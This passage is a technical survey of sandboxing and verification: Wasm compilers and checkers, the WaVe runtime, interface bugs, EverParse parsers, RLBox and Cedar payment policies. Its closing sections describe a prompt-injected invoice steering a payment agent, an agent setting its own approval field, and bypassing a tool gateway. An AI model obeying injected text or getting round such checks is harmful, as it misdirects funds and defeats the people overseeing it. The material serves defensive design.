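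One of the critical flaws was in Winch, a newer compiler in Wasmtime, and the other was in Cranelift's code for 64-bit Arm processors. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) explains that the code Cranelift compiled computed the same address in two ways, checked one result and loaded from the other. GitHub's *GHSA-jhxm-h53p-jm7w* (2026) limits this flaw to modules with 64-bit memories, on hosts that had switched off the default protections against speculative-execution attacks, so most hosts were safe from it. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on Intel-type processors, the version most production systems have used.

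The Arm bug was in a part of Cranelift that researchers had formally verified. They had modelled the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions and checked the model with a solver. Wasmtime 32 then changed the rules, and nobody updated the model. When the developers updated it in 2026, the solver found the same bug. They now plan to run the verification on every change to the rules.

### Proving the compiler: vWasm

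Cranelift has about 200,000 lines of code, and Fallin thinks proving the whole compiler correct could take something like a century of engineers' time. But the sandbox does not need a correct compiler. If the compiler turns an addition into a subtraction, the module computes the wrong answer but stays confined. It is enough to show that the machine code never leaves the sandbox, and this property has a much shorter specification than the correctness of the whole compiler.

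Bosamiya and colleagues proved this for vWasm, a compiler they wrote for the purpose. It has three stages. The first translates Wasm into simple instructions and optimises them. The second adds the sandbox checks, and the third prints the result as assembly code for Intel-type processors. The proof covers the second stage. In simplified form, the theorem is:

For every program c and every number of steps n, valid(run(sandbox(c), n)).

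Here sandbox(c) is the code that the second stage produces from c, and a state is valid if nothing forbidden, such as an access outside the module's memory, has happened so far. The theorem assumes that the run starts in a valid state, at a proper starting point, with a sandbox of reasonable size. The compiler may reject a program. Like the guarantee for an enforcement kernel, the theorem applies to every program c, including malicious ones.

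The second stage makes any input safe, so nobody has to trust the first. An error like Cranelift's in assigning registers could produce a wrong index, but the second stage would still confine the access. Random testing found more than 15 errors in vWasm that made programs compute wrong results, but none affected the sandbox's safety.

Where it can, vWasm confines a memory access by clearing the upper bits of the index. In a sandbox of 65,536 bytes, it would keep only the lowest 16 bits, so the index 70,000 would become 4,464. The Wasm standard requires a module to stop when it makes an out-of-bounds access like this, but under vWasm it may continue and corrupt its own data. Bosamiya and colleagues accepted this because it made the sandboxing simpler. vWasm could be changed to stop the module instead.

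### Translating into a safe language: rWasm

The second tool by Bosamiya and colleagues, rWasm, builds on others' work by translating a module into Rust, a language whose rules prevent a program from accessing memory that does not belong to it. The linear memory becomes an ordinary Rust array, and Rust checks each index before using it. The standard Rust compiler then produces the machine code.

Rust's "unsafe" keyword lets a programmer bypass these rules. The code rWasm generates begins with a declaration that forbids the keyword, so the Rust compiler rejects any generated code that contains it. A bug in rWasm might change what the module computes but could not let the module escape the sandbox.

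This argument has no machine-checked proof, because nobody has verified the Rust compiler. Bosamiya and colleagues point out that Rust's developers treat any hole in the language's safety rules as a security flaw, and that industry already relies on the language. But the compiler is large, and its usual input comes from programmers who want their programs to work, whereas here an attacker indirectly controls the input and can search for a module that triggers a compiler bug.

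The translation is also a convenient place to add a reference monitor, such as the two-state automaton that blocks sending after a secret is read. Bosamiya and colleagues added three tools during translation that record what a module does, each in 75 lines or fewer. A monitor that also stops the module could be added there, and the Rust compiler would optimise it together with the module's code.

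### Checking each compiled program: VeriWasm

VeriWasm, the tool that Johnson and colleagues describe in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й*, leaves the compiler alone and examines the machine code it produces. It accepts a program only if it can establish four things:

- Every access to linear memory stays within the memory or its guard region.
- Every access to the stack stays within the stack area, and a function writes only to its own local variables.
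- Every access to a global variable stays within the area for globals.
- Every jump, call and return goes to a legitimate place.

To check memory accesses, VeriWasm goes through each function and tracks what each register may hold. At the start, one register holds the base address of the sandbox's memory and the rest are marked "unknown". When an instruction clears the upper half of a register, VeriWasm marks that register "below 2³²". At each memory access, it requires one part of the address to be the base and the other parts to be below 2³². After a call to another function, it marks the registers "unknown" again, because that function may have changed them.

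VeriWasm accepts a check anywhere before the value is used. It cannot look for a fixed pattern of instructions before each access, because compilers move and merge checks to make programs faster.

Johnson and colleagues proved in the Coq proof assistant that the method is sound:

If verify(p) = safe, then p never gets stuck.

The proof uses a small processor model with 19 instructions, and the model defines no next step for an action that would break the sandbox. A program that attempts such an action is called "stuck", so a program that never gets stuck never attempts one. Working on the proof exposed four missing checks in early versions of the tool. In one case, the tool assumed the base register was correct at the start of each function but did not check it when one function called another.

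The team then tried VeriWasm on 11 known bugs from Lucet and older sandboxes, and it caught all of them. To be useful to Fastly, the checker also had to accept working programs, and it accepted all 119 correct programs in the test, including two libraries from Firefox and 103 programs that Fastly's customers were running.

VeriWasm missed the 2021 Cranelift bug. Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm's specification handled signed numbers incorrectly. The soundness theorem was true of the model, but the real processor behaved differently.

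### Comparing the three tools

Bosamiya and colleagues measured vWasm and rWasm on 30 small numerical programs. VeriWasm does not change the compiled program, so its only overhead is the time the check takes.

| Tool | What stays trusted | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| vWasm | The proof tools, the model of the processor, the stage that prints assembly code, and the assembler | Programs run 2 to 3 times as fast as in an interpreter, but take 3.5 to 7.5 times as long as with other compilers. |
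| rWasm | The Rust compiler | Programs run 3 to 26 per cent slower than with three leading compilers, and at about half the speed of the fastest one. |
| VeriWasm | The proof tools, the model, the disassembler that reads the machine code, and the match between the proved method and the actual tool | Programs run at full speed. Checking takes a median of 1.7 seconds, and about three minutes for the slowest Fastly program. |

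vWasm is slow because its first stage does little optimisation. Others could improve that stage without changing the proof. When Bosamiya and colleagues switched off the sandboxing stage, running times changed by only 0.2 per cent. rWasm's drawback is its compile time. It took 137 seconds on average to compile a test program, almost all of it inside the Rust compiler, while vWasm took 16 seconds.

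For a builder today, compatibility is the larger difficulty. VeriWasm checks code from Lucet, and Fallin notes that it does not work with Wasmtime or with newer versions of Cranelift, which optimise more aggressively. vWasm supports only one type of processor. rWasm works wherever Rust does, so it is the easiest of the three to adopt, but its safety argument is the least formal.

A checker and a verified compiler can fail in different ways, and Bosamiya and colleagues would ideally use both. vWasm, the verified compiler, needs a model of only the few instructions it emits, while a checker has to handle whatever another compiler produces. But a checker keeps working when the compiler changes, as long as the new code follows the patterns it recognises.

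### Why these proofs stop at the host functions

All three tools deal with the module's own instructions. When the module calls a host function, the processor runs runtime code outside the sandbox, which can access all of the process's memory and make requests to the operating system. VeriWasm can confirm that a call goes to a valid target, but it does not examine the code there.

*WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues) shows how that code can go wrong. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, is a standard set of host functions for using files, clocks and the network. One of them deletes a directory. The runtime has to check that the directory's name lies inside the module's memory, translate the name into a real path, and check that the path is inside the part of the disk assigned to the module before calling the operating system. The Wasmer runtime translated the name and checked the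 resulting path, but then passed the original name to the operating system. A module could therefore delete directories anywhere the host could. Eight other functions in Wasmer handled the path correctly.

Bounds checks can also fail because of arithmetic overflow. NaCl, an earlier sandbox from Google, checked a request for shared memory by adding the starting position to the length and comparing the sum with the size of the memory. If the sum has only 32 bits, a start of 4,294,967,000 and a length of 1,000 add up to 704, so the request passes the check even though it begins far outside the memory. Johnson and colleagues found similar overflows in the Wasm runtimes Wasmer and WAMR.

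### Verifying the runtime: WaVe

WaVe is a runtime that provides 45 WASI functions. Its authors specified three properties that must hold whatever the module does:

- *Memory isolation.* When the runtime or the operating system reads or writes memory for a module, it stays within that module's linear memory.
- *File isolation.* The module can use only files in the directory assigned to it.
- *Network isolation.* The module can open only ordinary internet connections, and only to addresses on a list that it cannot change.

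A full specification of an operating system would be enormous, so WaVe describes only how each system call could affect these three properties. For instance, it describes the call that reads from a file as "writes up to this many bytes, starting at this address" and "uses this file". It leaves out how the file system finds the data.

A verification tool called Prusti goes through the code of each host function, lists these effects, and proves that every effect on the list is allowed, whatever arguments a module supplies. The list is empty when the module starts, so by induction every effect on it is still allowed after any sequence of calls.

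File paths need the most care. WaVe tracks the depth of a path, adding one for each directory and subtracting one for each "..", which means "go up a level". For the path "photos/../../secret.txt", the depth goes from 1 to 0 to −1, which is outside the sandbox's directory, so WaVe rejects it. A symbolic link, a file that points to another place, could lead outside the directory without making the depth negative. WaVe therefore replaces all links with the paths they point to before counting. The proof shows that no links remain in the result. It leaves out whether WaVe followed each link correctly, because a mistake there could open the wrong file but not one outside the directory.

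WaVe has 7,264 lines of code and proof. Of these, 1,357 are trusted, including 43 for the three properties and 567 that describe the system calls. Prusti and the operating system are also in the trusted computing base. The team tested the trusted lines with random inputs for 24 hours and found one bug. WaVe did not close a directory when it shut a module down, which could eventually leave the host unable to open more files but did not break isolation.

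Verification did not make WaVe slow. On five common host functions, calls took between 1.1 and 4.1 times as long as direct calls to the operating system, with an average of 2.2, compared with 2.4 for Wasmtime. In a test with the SQLite database, which made 811,000 such calls, WaVe added 11 per cent to the time spent in them and Wasmtime added 59 per cent. WaVe was slower at opening files because its handling of links was less refined. Johnson and colleagues did not aim for speed, but they think simplifying the code for the verifier also made it easier for the compiler to optimise.

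WaVe's guarantee has several conditions. Each module may run only one thread. The assigned directory must not contain special files, such as the one Linux uses to expose a process's own memory. No other program may change the directory just after WaVe has checked a path, because it could swap an ordinary file for a link. WaVe also relies on an unverified system routine to load the module's code.

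Johnson and colleagues suggest combining WaVe, which covers the host functions, with VeriWasm, which covers the module. They call the result an "almost complete" guarantee of isolation. The published versions are not quite compatible, because VeriWasm checks code compiled by Lucet, and the tests of WaVe used a different compiler.

### Memory errors inside the module

The sandbox checks that an access falls within the linear memory, but not that it falls within the right array. Suppose an image decoder written in C keeps a picture's title in bytes 1,000 to 1,015 and its width in the next four bytes. A file with a 20-character title will overwrite the width. All 20 writes are inside the linear memory, so the sandbox allows them, and the decoder continues with a width the attacker chose.

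Bosamiya and colleagues tested a real flaw of this kind in an old version of the image converter netpbm. Without a sandbox, a malicious picture crashed the program in a way that might have let the attacker run code. With vWasm or rWasm, the module stopped and the host kept running. But an overflow that stays inside the linear memory can go unnoticed. Some attacks are easier in Wasm because its modules lack defences against stack overflows that ordinary programs have.

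If a module stores the number of a function it is about to call, an attacker who controls the linear memory can replace it with the number of another function of the same type. If the module is about to delete a temporary file, the attacker can change the name, and WaVe will allow the deletion of any other file in the assigned directory. The attacker can also choose what the module returns, so a decoder might return a different picture from the one in the file, or a width and height that do not match the number of pixels. The host needs to treat everything the module returns as hostile input, and Mozilla's engineers use the RLBox framework to help them do this in Firefox.

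## Checking data that crosses the boundary

A compartment confines the remainder's code, but trusted code still has to read the compartment's output. Firefox reads the text layout that a sandboxed font library returns, and the helicopter's mission manager reads positions from the camera. If trusted code uses a false length, pointer or index without checking it, the trusted code does the damage itself, with its own rights, and neither a kernel nor a sandbox will block it.

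### A false length

The image converter ImageMagick relies on the Ghostscript library, which has a long record of serious security flaws. The research tool Cali isolates the library in a separate process and gives it only a shared region of memory. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* that one small function defeats this isolation. Ghostscript calls the function to pass a text message to ImageMagick, and supplies the destination address, the source address and the length. ImageMagick then copies that many bytes from the source to the destination.

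An uncompromised library might send "Page 1 of 10" with a length of 12. Suppose ImageMagick has set aside 256 bytes for messages, and an attacker who controls the library gives a length of 5,000. ImageMagick then copies past the end of the buffer and overwrites more than 4,700 bytes of the memory after it. The attacker can also choose the destination, which lets them write anything anywhere in ImageMagick's memory. Cali can't prevent this, because ImageMagick's own code does the writing.

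If ImageMagick checked only the length, the library could still choose where the text is written. ImageMagick has to keep its own record of the buffer's address and length, ignore the address from the library, and reject any text that does not fit.

Some faults don't involve a false value. A trusted component may fail if the other side calls a function before calling the setup function it depends on. It may also leak its own memory addresses or leftover secrets in a reply.

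### How common such faults are

Lefeuvre and colleagues built a testing tool called ConfFuzz to count these faults. It takes an ordinary program, treats one component as malicious, and alters the arguments, return values and shared data it passes to another. A memory checker reports any resulting error in the receiving component. ConfFuzz found 629 distinct bugs in 39 pairings of components from 25 popular programs. Only three pairings had none. In more than three quarters of the pairings, at least one bug made the receiving component write to memory incorrectly.

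Programmers who trusted both sides wrote most of this software, so the numbers mainly show how much work a new boundary creates, not how often careful designers fail. ConfFuzz also tested only one configuration of each program and must have missed some bugs. Older boundaries have such faults too. The web server Nginx has long separated its workers from a more privileged master process, but ConfFuzz found a decade-old bug that let a worker corrupt the master's memory, though only in a very limited way.

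The number of functions in an interface did not predict the number of bugs. ConfFuzz found 71 bugs in Apache's interface for add-on modules, which had only one function in the test. That function passes a structure with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers into the server's internals. One of these modules converts Markdown using a separate library. Drawing the boundary around the library instead of the module reduced the number of bugs by a factor of 5.5, even though the library has four functions. In the three pairings without bugs, data flowed only one way. For instance, the program *su* sends log entries to an audit library and uses nothing the library returns.

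In *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026) still describe such bugs as widespread, largely based on the same data. They are developing a system in which ConfFuzz finds a bug, a language model writes a patch, and ConfFuzz tests the patch. In their example, the video program FFmpeg receives the address of a string from a sandboxed library and compares the string with another. A patch that rejects the address zero prevents one crash, but any other invalid address still causes a crash, and a string without an end marker makes the comparison continue into other memory. Hu and colleagues have tried the system on one sample bug so far, and a patch that passes random testing can still be wrong.

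### From a format description to a proved parser

A parser is code that reads a sequence of bytes and works out what its parts are. Programmers often write parsers by hand, even for formats in which one field determines the size of the next. A file in Linux that had handled TCP headers for some 20 years still lacked a bounds check until 2019, as Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*. Their alternative is EverParse, a tool that generates the parser together with a proof:

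1. An engineer describes the format in a language called 3D, which looks like C's type definitions with conditions added. For example, the description of a pair of numbers can require the first to be no larger than the second.
2. EverParse translates the description into F*, a language for writing programs with proofs, and generates C code from it. The proofs need no human help. EverParse rejects a description if its own arithmetic could overflow.
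3. The engineer replaces the hand-written parser with the generated one.

The central guarantee is:

For every sequence of bytes b, the parser accepts b if and only if b fits the description.

The proofs also show that the parser never reads outside its input, that its arithmetic never overflows, and that it reads each byte at most once.

One message in Windows contains a table and an offset that gives the table's position. Suppose the message may take up 100 bytes and the table has 16 entries of 4 bytes each, or 64 bytes. A programmer might check that offset + 64 ≤ 100. As in the NaCl sandbox, the 32-bit sum can overflow, so an offset of 4,294,967,290 gives 58 and passes. A ready-made condition in 3D avoids the addition:

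64 ≤ 100 and offset ≤ 100 − 64

Three 4-byte fields come before the table, so the description also requires an offset of at least 12. The generated parser accepts only offsets from 12 to 36.

Reading each byte only once matters when the sender can change a message during the check. On Windows, a virtual machine (the guest) may share memory with the host to avoid copying. If the host checks a length and later reads it again, the guest may have changed it in between. An EverParse parser can check the message and copy the values the host needs in a single pass. Changing a byte during that pass gives the guest no advantage, because it could have sent that byte in the first place.

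### EverParse in Windows

Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. Hyper-V's virtual switch carries network packets to and from the guest machines. It runs in the host's kernel, so a parsing mistake there could let a guest take over the host. Ramananandro's talk *EverParse*, given to engineers who write internet standards, reports that EverParse code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud.

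Swamy and colleagues published these sizes, which leave out C header files:

| Format | Lines of description | Lines of generated C |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual switch, four protocols | 5,026 | 22,393 |
| TCP | 279 | 1,689 |
| UDP | 27 | 150 |

Ramananandro later reported about 6,000 lines of description and 30,000 lines of code for the virtual switch. Reviewers can concentrate on the description, which is less than a quarter as long as the code. In the 2022 version, EverParse took 82 seconds to process all of the virtual switch's formats.

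Microsoft would deploy the parsers only if they added no more than 2 per cent to the processing time per byte, and they met this limit. A separate security team tested them with random inputs and found no bugs. Several of the testing tools stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their random messages before they reached the code behind the parsers.

In one message, the layout of one array depends on running totals from another, so the engineers had to write a small program inside the description to check that layout. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the description harder to reason about.

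The 2022 version could not describe formats that nest inside themselves. In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) added support for a class of these formats, including CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON. Their parsers use a fixed amount of stack memory, so an attacker cannot exhaust it with a deeply nested message. They also proved that the strict form of CBOR has only one encoding for each value. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to change a message's bytes, and so its hash, without changing its meaning.

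### What a correct parser leaves open

Like any specification, the format description may be wrong. *3DGen* (2024) uses language models to draft these descriptions, but notes that somebody must still audit them. MITRE, which publishes security guidance for embedded devices, warns that even a trivial edit to the generated parser invalidates the guarantee.

Security can also fail when two components read the same message differently. In 2025, attackers could bypass the login on some Palo Alto firewalls because two layers of software interpreted a web address differently. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) cites this and similar flaws as the reason for its design, which uses EverParse to generate a gate that reads each request and checks it against a table of access rules. EverParse turns a 245-line description into about 4,000 lines of C, and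 seL4 ensures that every request goes through the gate. The paper proves that the gate applies the rules faithfully, but not that the rules themselves are secure.

A well-formed message can be false. A parser can check that a latitude is between −90 and 90 degrees, but not that it is the aircraft's actual latitude. If the mission manager has a second source of position data, such as satellite navigation, it can compare the two positions, though someone has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

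### RLBox: making the compiler ask for a check

A parser suits messages that arrive as a block of bytes, but a browser and its image library exchange hundreds of small values through function calls and shared structures. Programmers easily forget to check one. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) report in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* that they made many such mistakes when they began to sandbox Firefox's libraries, and that they found many of the bugs only after building a tool to help.

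The tool, RLBox, relies on C++ types, which determine what operations the compiler allows on a value. It gives every value from the sandboxed library a type that marks it as untrusted, and the compiler rejects code that uses such a value where a mistake could be dangerous. RLBox adds some checks itself, such as one that keeps a pointer inside the sandbox's memory. For the rest, the programmer must write a validation function, which examines the value and returns it with an ordinary type.

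When Firefox decodes a JPEG, for example, it checks that the current row number is less than the image's height, then uses the row number to calculate where to put the pixels. Both numbers are in memory that the JPEG library can change. If an image has 600 rows, a malicious library could set the row number to 10 during the check and change it to 1,000,000 just before the calculation, making the browser use an address far outside the image. To be safe, the browser must copy the row number out of shared memory, then check and use only the copy.

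The compiler can require a validation function, but it cannot check that the function is correct. To skip part of its input, the JPEG library gives Firefox a number of bytes. The original code compares this number with the amount of data left. A negative number passes that comparison and moves the reading position backwards, possibly to before the start of the buffer. A programmer could copy this incomplete comparison into a validation function, and the program would still compile. Each validation function is therefore a small handwritten specification. Narayan and colleagues assume that all of them are correct. Lefeuvre and colleagues consider RLBox the most comprehensive of the defences they compared, but they make the same point about its manual checks.

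With RLBox and a software sandbox, web pages took about 3 per cent longer to load in tests. Graphite, which arranges the letters of complex scripts, was the first library that Firefox isolated this way in its public releases. It runs in a WebAssembly sandbox.

In 2026, Mozilla searched Firefox for security bugs with Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists a bug that allowed escape from an RLBox sandbox through a gap in the logic that checks values passed to the trusted side. In another bug, which needed no malformed data, a compromised web-page process could send any image to the privileged main process as desktop wallpaper, and the main process would decode it. If the decoder had a flaw, the attacker could then have used it to escape the sandbox. It is safer to decode the image in a compartment, because the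 main process would have to parse the image to check its format.

### The confused deputy

The main process in the wallpaper bug used its own rights on behalf of a process that lacked them. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. The deputy "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", as quoted in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), and cannot keep the two authorities apart. Other confused deputies include the print service that overwrites its own billing record at a user's request and a coding agent that follows instructions from a web page while using the rights of the person who installed it.

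Lefeuvre and colleagues show how a confused deputy can give away a secret key. Some designs protect the encryption library OpenSSL by isolating its keys together with the innermost encryption functions. The rest of the program calls such a function with the length and the addresses of the data, the result and the key. An attacker who controls the rest of the program can pass the address of the secret key as the *data* and the address of a key the attacker already knows as the *key*. Every address and length in this call is valid, and the function encrypts the secret key with the known key and returns the result, which the attacker can decrypt.

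Capabilities prevent this if the caller has to hand over a capability for the data. The caller has none for the memory that holds the secret key, so it cannot ask the function to read the key. Heiser concludes that seL4 is not prone to confused-deputy attacks. That can be true only for requests that refer to an object, and many requests contain only information. When the camera reports a false position, the mission manager responds by using its own right to steer the aircraft, and the report refers to no object that a capability could protect.

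Capabilities for whole objects also don't restrict ordinary pointers inside a component. CHERI, a processor design, turns each pointer into an unforgeable token with fixed bounds. That would stop ImageMagick from copying text to an address the library made up. Lefeuvre and colleagues rate CHERI as partial protection, because a wrong number or misleading text can do harm without an invalid pointer, and because programs need changes to benefit fully. For OpenSSL, they recommend redesigning the interface so that the isolated part keeps its own list of valid keys and refuses to treat the keys' memory as data.

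### Filters and monitors from the CASE programme

CASE, the DARPA programme that followed HACMS, produced tools for adding checks to the channels of an existing design. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, demonstrate them on a surveillance drone with an older, unverified route planner. The team moved the planner into a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and surrounded it with small components of three kinds:

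- A *filter* drops any message that does not fit its specification. Three filters check what arrives by radio, and a fourth checks the planner's flight plans.
- A *monitor* raises an alert when messages break a rule. One monitor compares flight plans with the areas the drone must avoid or stay within, and another detects when the planner stops responding.
- A *gate* blocks messages under certain conditions. The drone's gate passes messages only from ground stations whose software has passed a remote integrity check.

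A monitor can relate several streams of messages over time. According to *Take a SEAT*, a presentation of the method, the designers write the monitor's rules in a logic that refers only to the past. The monitor can therefore check the rules at each step using only the messages so far, as Schneider's security automata do.

*Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Cofer, 2021) describes how a separate evaluation team attacked the drone. Malicious code inside the planner replaced its route with one through a forbidden zone. A filter that checks only the format would not drop such a plan. The area monitor detected the violation and raised an alert that sent the drone back to base. The team also sent malformed messages from the ground, and a filter blocked them.

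The engineers stated what each filter and monitor must do as an AGREE contract, the kind HACMS had used for its components. A tool called SPLAT then generated a program from each contract and proved that the program matches it. The programs are in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, so the proofs extend to the machine code. CakeML manages memory automatically, which makes the timing of its programs harder to predict. This had caused no trouble in the team's examples, but Cofer and colleagues advise caution where timing requirements are strict.

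Product engineers with no background in formal methods then used the tools in a laboratory on the cockpit system of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. They wanted to connect wireless tablets without exposing the avionics, and they wrote the specifications for the filters and monitors with some help from the researchers. One monitor checks planes' position broadcasts for forged aircraft, for example by testing whether position and speed change consistently. A forged aircraft that moved realistically could presumably pass.

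Several parts of the demonstration had no proof. The engineers wrote the network adapters and the proxies that decrypt messages for inspection by hand. The seL4 proofs did not cover that board's processor. The more complex monitors also ran more slowly than expected, so the engineers had to optimise them.

### Reviewing one channel

A reviewer can apply these lessons to one channel at a time. Suppose the document viewer sends each finished page as an image to a trusted component that draws it on the screen.

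1. List everything that crosses, including return values, error codes, shared memory and the order of calls. Note what the receiver has the right to do. Here the message contains a width, a height and the pixels, and the receiver can draw on the screen.
2. Remove whatever the receiver does not need, starting with pointers and shared structures. The drawing component can choose where to store the image, so the message needs no address.
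3. Make sure the sender cannot change the data after the check. Copy the message to private memory first, or use a parser that reads each byte once.
4. Describe the format exactly and generate the parser. The description might limit width and height to 10,000 each and require exactly 4 × width × height bytes of pixels. The largest result, 400,000,000, fits in 32 bits.
5. For every object that a message names, decide whose rights the receiver will use. Lefeuvre and colleagues advise components to exchange file paths instead of open files. But a trusted component that opens any path it receives is a confused deputy, so it must first check that the sender may use that file.
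6. Assume that the message is well formed and false, and write down the worst result. The viewer could draw a fake password box. A border that the viewer cannot draw over would at least show which program the box belongs to.
7. Follow the data further. In about a third of the sandbox pairings that Lefeuvre and colleagues tested, bad data crashed more than one component. The download tool curl, for example, passed a false length from one library straight on to another.
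8. Confirm the four points that the CASE tools record for each filter: the code meets its specification, the filter is still connected in the right place, no other route goes around it, and the specification serves its purpose in the system. Repeat this after every design change.
9. Attack the channel from the untrusted side. Include well-formed messages with harmful contents, since a good parser will stop random bytes before they test anything else.

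## Adding a policy layer that decides which actions are allowed

An isolation kernel can keep a program off the network, and a generated parser can reject a malformed message, but neither checks whether a well-formed payment of 80,000 euros is allowed. A company that lets software pay its bills needs a component that checks each payment against written rules before it goes out. This component is a reference monitor for actions that matter to the business, such as payments, file changes and calls to outside services.

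Anyone who relies on a policy layer needs separate evidence that the checker applies the rules correctly, that the rules express what their author meant, and that every action goes through the checker. Even a flawless checker will enforce a bad rule, and it can't apply a good rule to a request that the software sends to the bank by another route.

### Four rules in Cedar

Cedar, developed at Amazon, is a language for such rules. Branscombe (2026) reports in *Cedar* that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has donated the language to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. An application sends the Cedar engine a request that names a principal (whoever is acting), an action and a resource, and the engine returns "allow" or "deny".

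Suppose a company has an AI agent called "books" that pays its invoices. When the agent makes a payment, the resource is the supplier, and the context holds facts about that one request, such as the amount. The company writes four rules:

```
// Rule 1
permit (principal == Agent::"books", action == Action::"readInvoice", resource);

// Rule 2
permit (principal == Agent::"books", action == Action::"pay", resource)
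when { resource.approved && context.euros <= 1000 };

// Rule 3
permit (principal == Agent::"books", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.approved && context.euros <= 10000 && context.managerSigned };

// Rule 4
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.accountJustChanged };
```

The agent may read any invoice. It may pay an approved supplier up to 1,000 euros, or up to 10,000 if a manager has signed. Nobody may pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed, because a common fraud starts with a fake notice of a new account number.

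If a "forbid" rule matches a request, Cedar denies it whatever the other rules allow. Otherwise the request needs at least one matching "permit" rule. Here are two requests, both for payments to approved suppliers:

| | 800 euros, no signature, account unchanged | 4,000 euros, signed, account changed yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | No match, because it covers reading | No match, because it covers reading |
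| Rule 2 | Match | No match, because the amount is too high |
| Rule 3 | No match, because nobody signed | Match |
| Rule 4 | No match | Match |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. Skipping a "permit" rule is safe, since it can only lead to a refusal. But if the supplier's record has no *accountJustChanged* field, rule 4 causes an error, and skipping it lets a suspicious payment through. Developers can prevent this by giving Cedar a schema, which lists the fields that each kind of object has. Cedar's validator then rejects any rule that might read a missing field. The records must still match the schema.

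### A proved model and a tested engine

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. Cedar's developers used it to write a compact working model of the engine and the validator. They proved several facts about the model, including these:

- If any "forbid" rule matches, the answer is "deny".
- The answer is never "allow" unless some "permit" rule matches.
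- The order of the rules makes no difference, and neither does repeating one.
- A rule that passes the validator cannot fail because of a missing field or a value of the wrong type. It can still fail in a few other ways, such as when a sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit integers.

Applications run a different program, which the developers wrote in Rust and have not proved correct. Instead, they test it against the model by giving both programs the same randomly generated rules, records and requests. Any difference in the answers points to a bug in one of the programs. The generator must avoid producing mostly requests that name people and actions found in no rule, because both programs would then deny nearly everything, and their agreement would be little evidence that the Rust program is correct.

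*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and that random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. Some of the Rust code, such as the parser that reads the rules, has no counterpart in the model, so the developers test it on its own.

Branscombe calls the Cedar engine formally verified, but it is verified in a weaker sense than seL4. The seL4 proof covers the C code, whereas Cedar's proofs cover a model that random tests compare with the running Rust code. A difference that the tests miss could let a forbidden payment through. But the developers can rewrite the Rust code for speed without redoing any proof, and the tests will probably catch a mistake.

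### Getting every action to the checker

Cedar only evaluates whether a request is allowed. The application has to call Cedar before every payment, enforce the result and supply accurate facts. If the agent fills in the *managerSigned* field itself, it can approve its own payments even though all of Cedar's theorems still hold.

One way to ensure that the policy is consulted is to put the check between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Prove it part 2* describes a service that applies Cedar rules at a gateway before any tool runs. The gateway covers only the tools behind it, so if an agent can also start programs and open network connections, the compartment has to prevent it from using them to bypass the gateway.

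### Asking a solver about a change

Suppose a colleague finds rules 2 and 3 repetitive and proposes to merge them:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"books", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.approved && (context.euros <= 1000 || context.managerSigned) };
```

The new rule looks like a tidier version of the old ones. To find out whether it is, a tool can turn both sets of rules into formulas. Write *a* for "the supplier is approved", *c* for "the account has just changed", *m* for "a manager has signed" and *e* for the amount:

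Old: a and not c and (e ≤ 1,000 or (e ≤ 10,000 and m))

New: a and not c and (e ≤ 1,000 or m)

The tool then has a solver search for values that make New true and Old false. The solver might find an approved supplier, an unchanged account, a signature and an amount of 10,001 euros. The merged rule has lost the upper limit, so a manager's signature now covers a payment of any size. If the colleague puts the limit back and runs the query again, the solver finds that no such values exist. This result covers every possible request, which no set of test cases could do.

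Cedar's designers kept the language small, for instance by leaving out loops, partly so that a tool could always translate a rule into a formula that a solver can decide. They also proved in Lean that the translation preserves the meaning of the rules.

Similar tools exist for other languages. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces one for CEL, a small language for writing conditions, and argues that the need has grown because AI agents now write policies too. An agent may produce a policy that passes all the existing tests but fails badly on other inputs.

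Comparing the new rules with the old ones cannot reveal a mistake that both share. For example, both versions of the payment rules allow a payment of −500 euros, because −500 is less than 1,000. The solver can find this mistake, but only if someone thinks to check whether the rules allow any payment of zero or less.

### When the remainder is an AI agent

A patient team could at least begin to specify the document viewer, but it is hard to see how one would start specifying an AI agent. The agent receives a request in ordinary language, reads whatever it finds and chooses its next tool call. Its behaviour comes from training, and the text it reads can change that behaviour. For example, an invoice might include a line telling the agent to pay a different account, and the agent might obey. This attack is known as prompt injection. The unspecified program U therefore includes the agent and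 everyone who can put text in front of it.

NVIDIA designed OpenShell, its software for running agents, to address this problem. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor in each sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy, which can let an agent use a web service to read data but not to write it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys outside the agent's workload and inserts them only after the checks pass. An agent that bypassed the supervisor would therefore reach the service without a key.

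Agents on long jobs end up needing permissions that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can ask for them. After a refusal, the agent may draft a narrow change to its own network policy. A developer approves or rejects the draft from outside the sandbox, and an approved change takes effect while the agent is still running.

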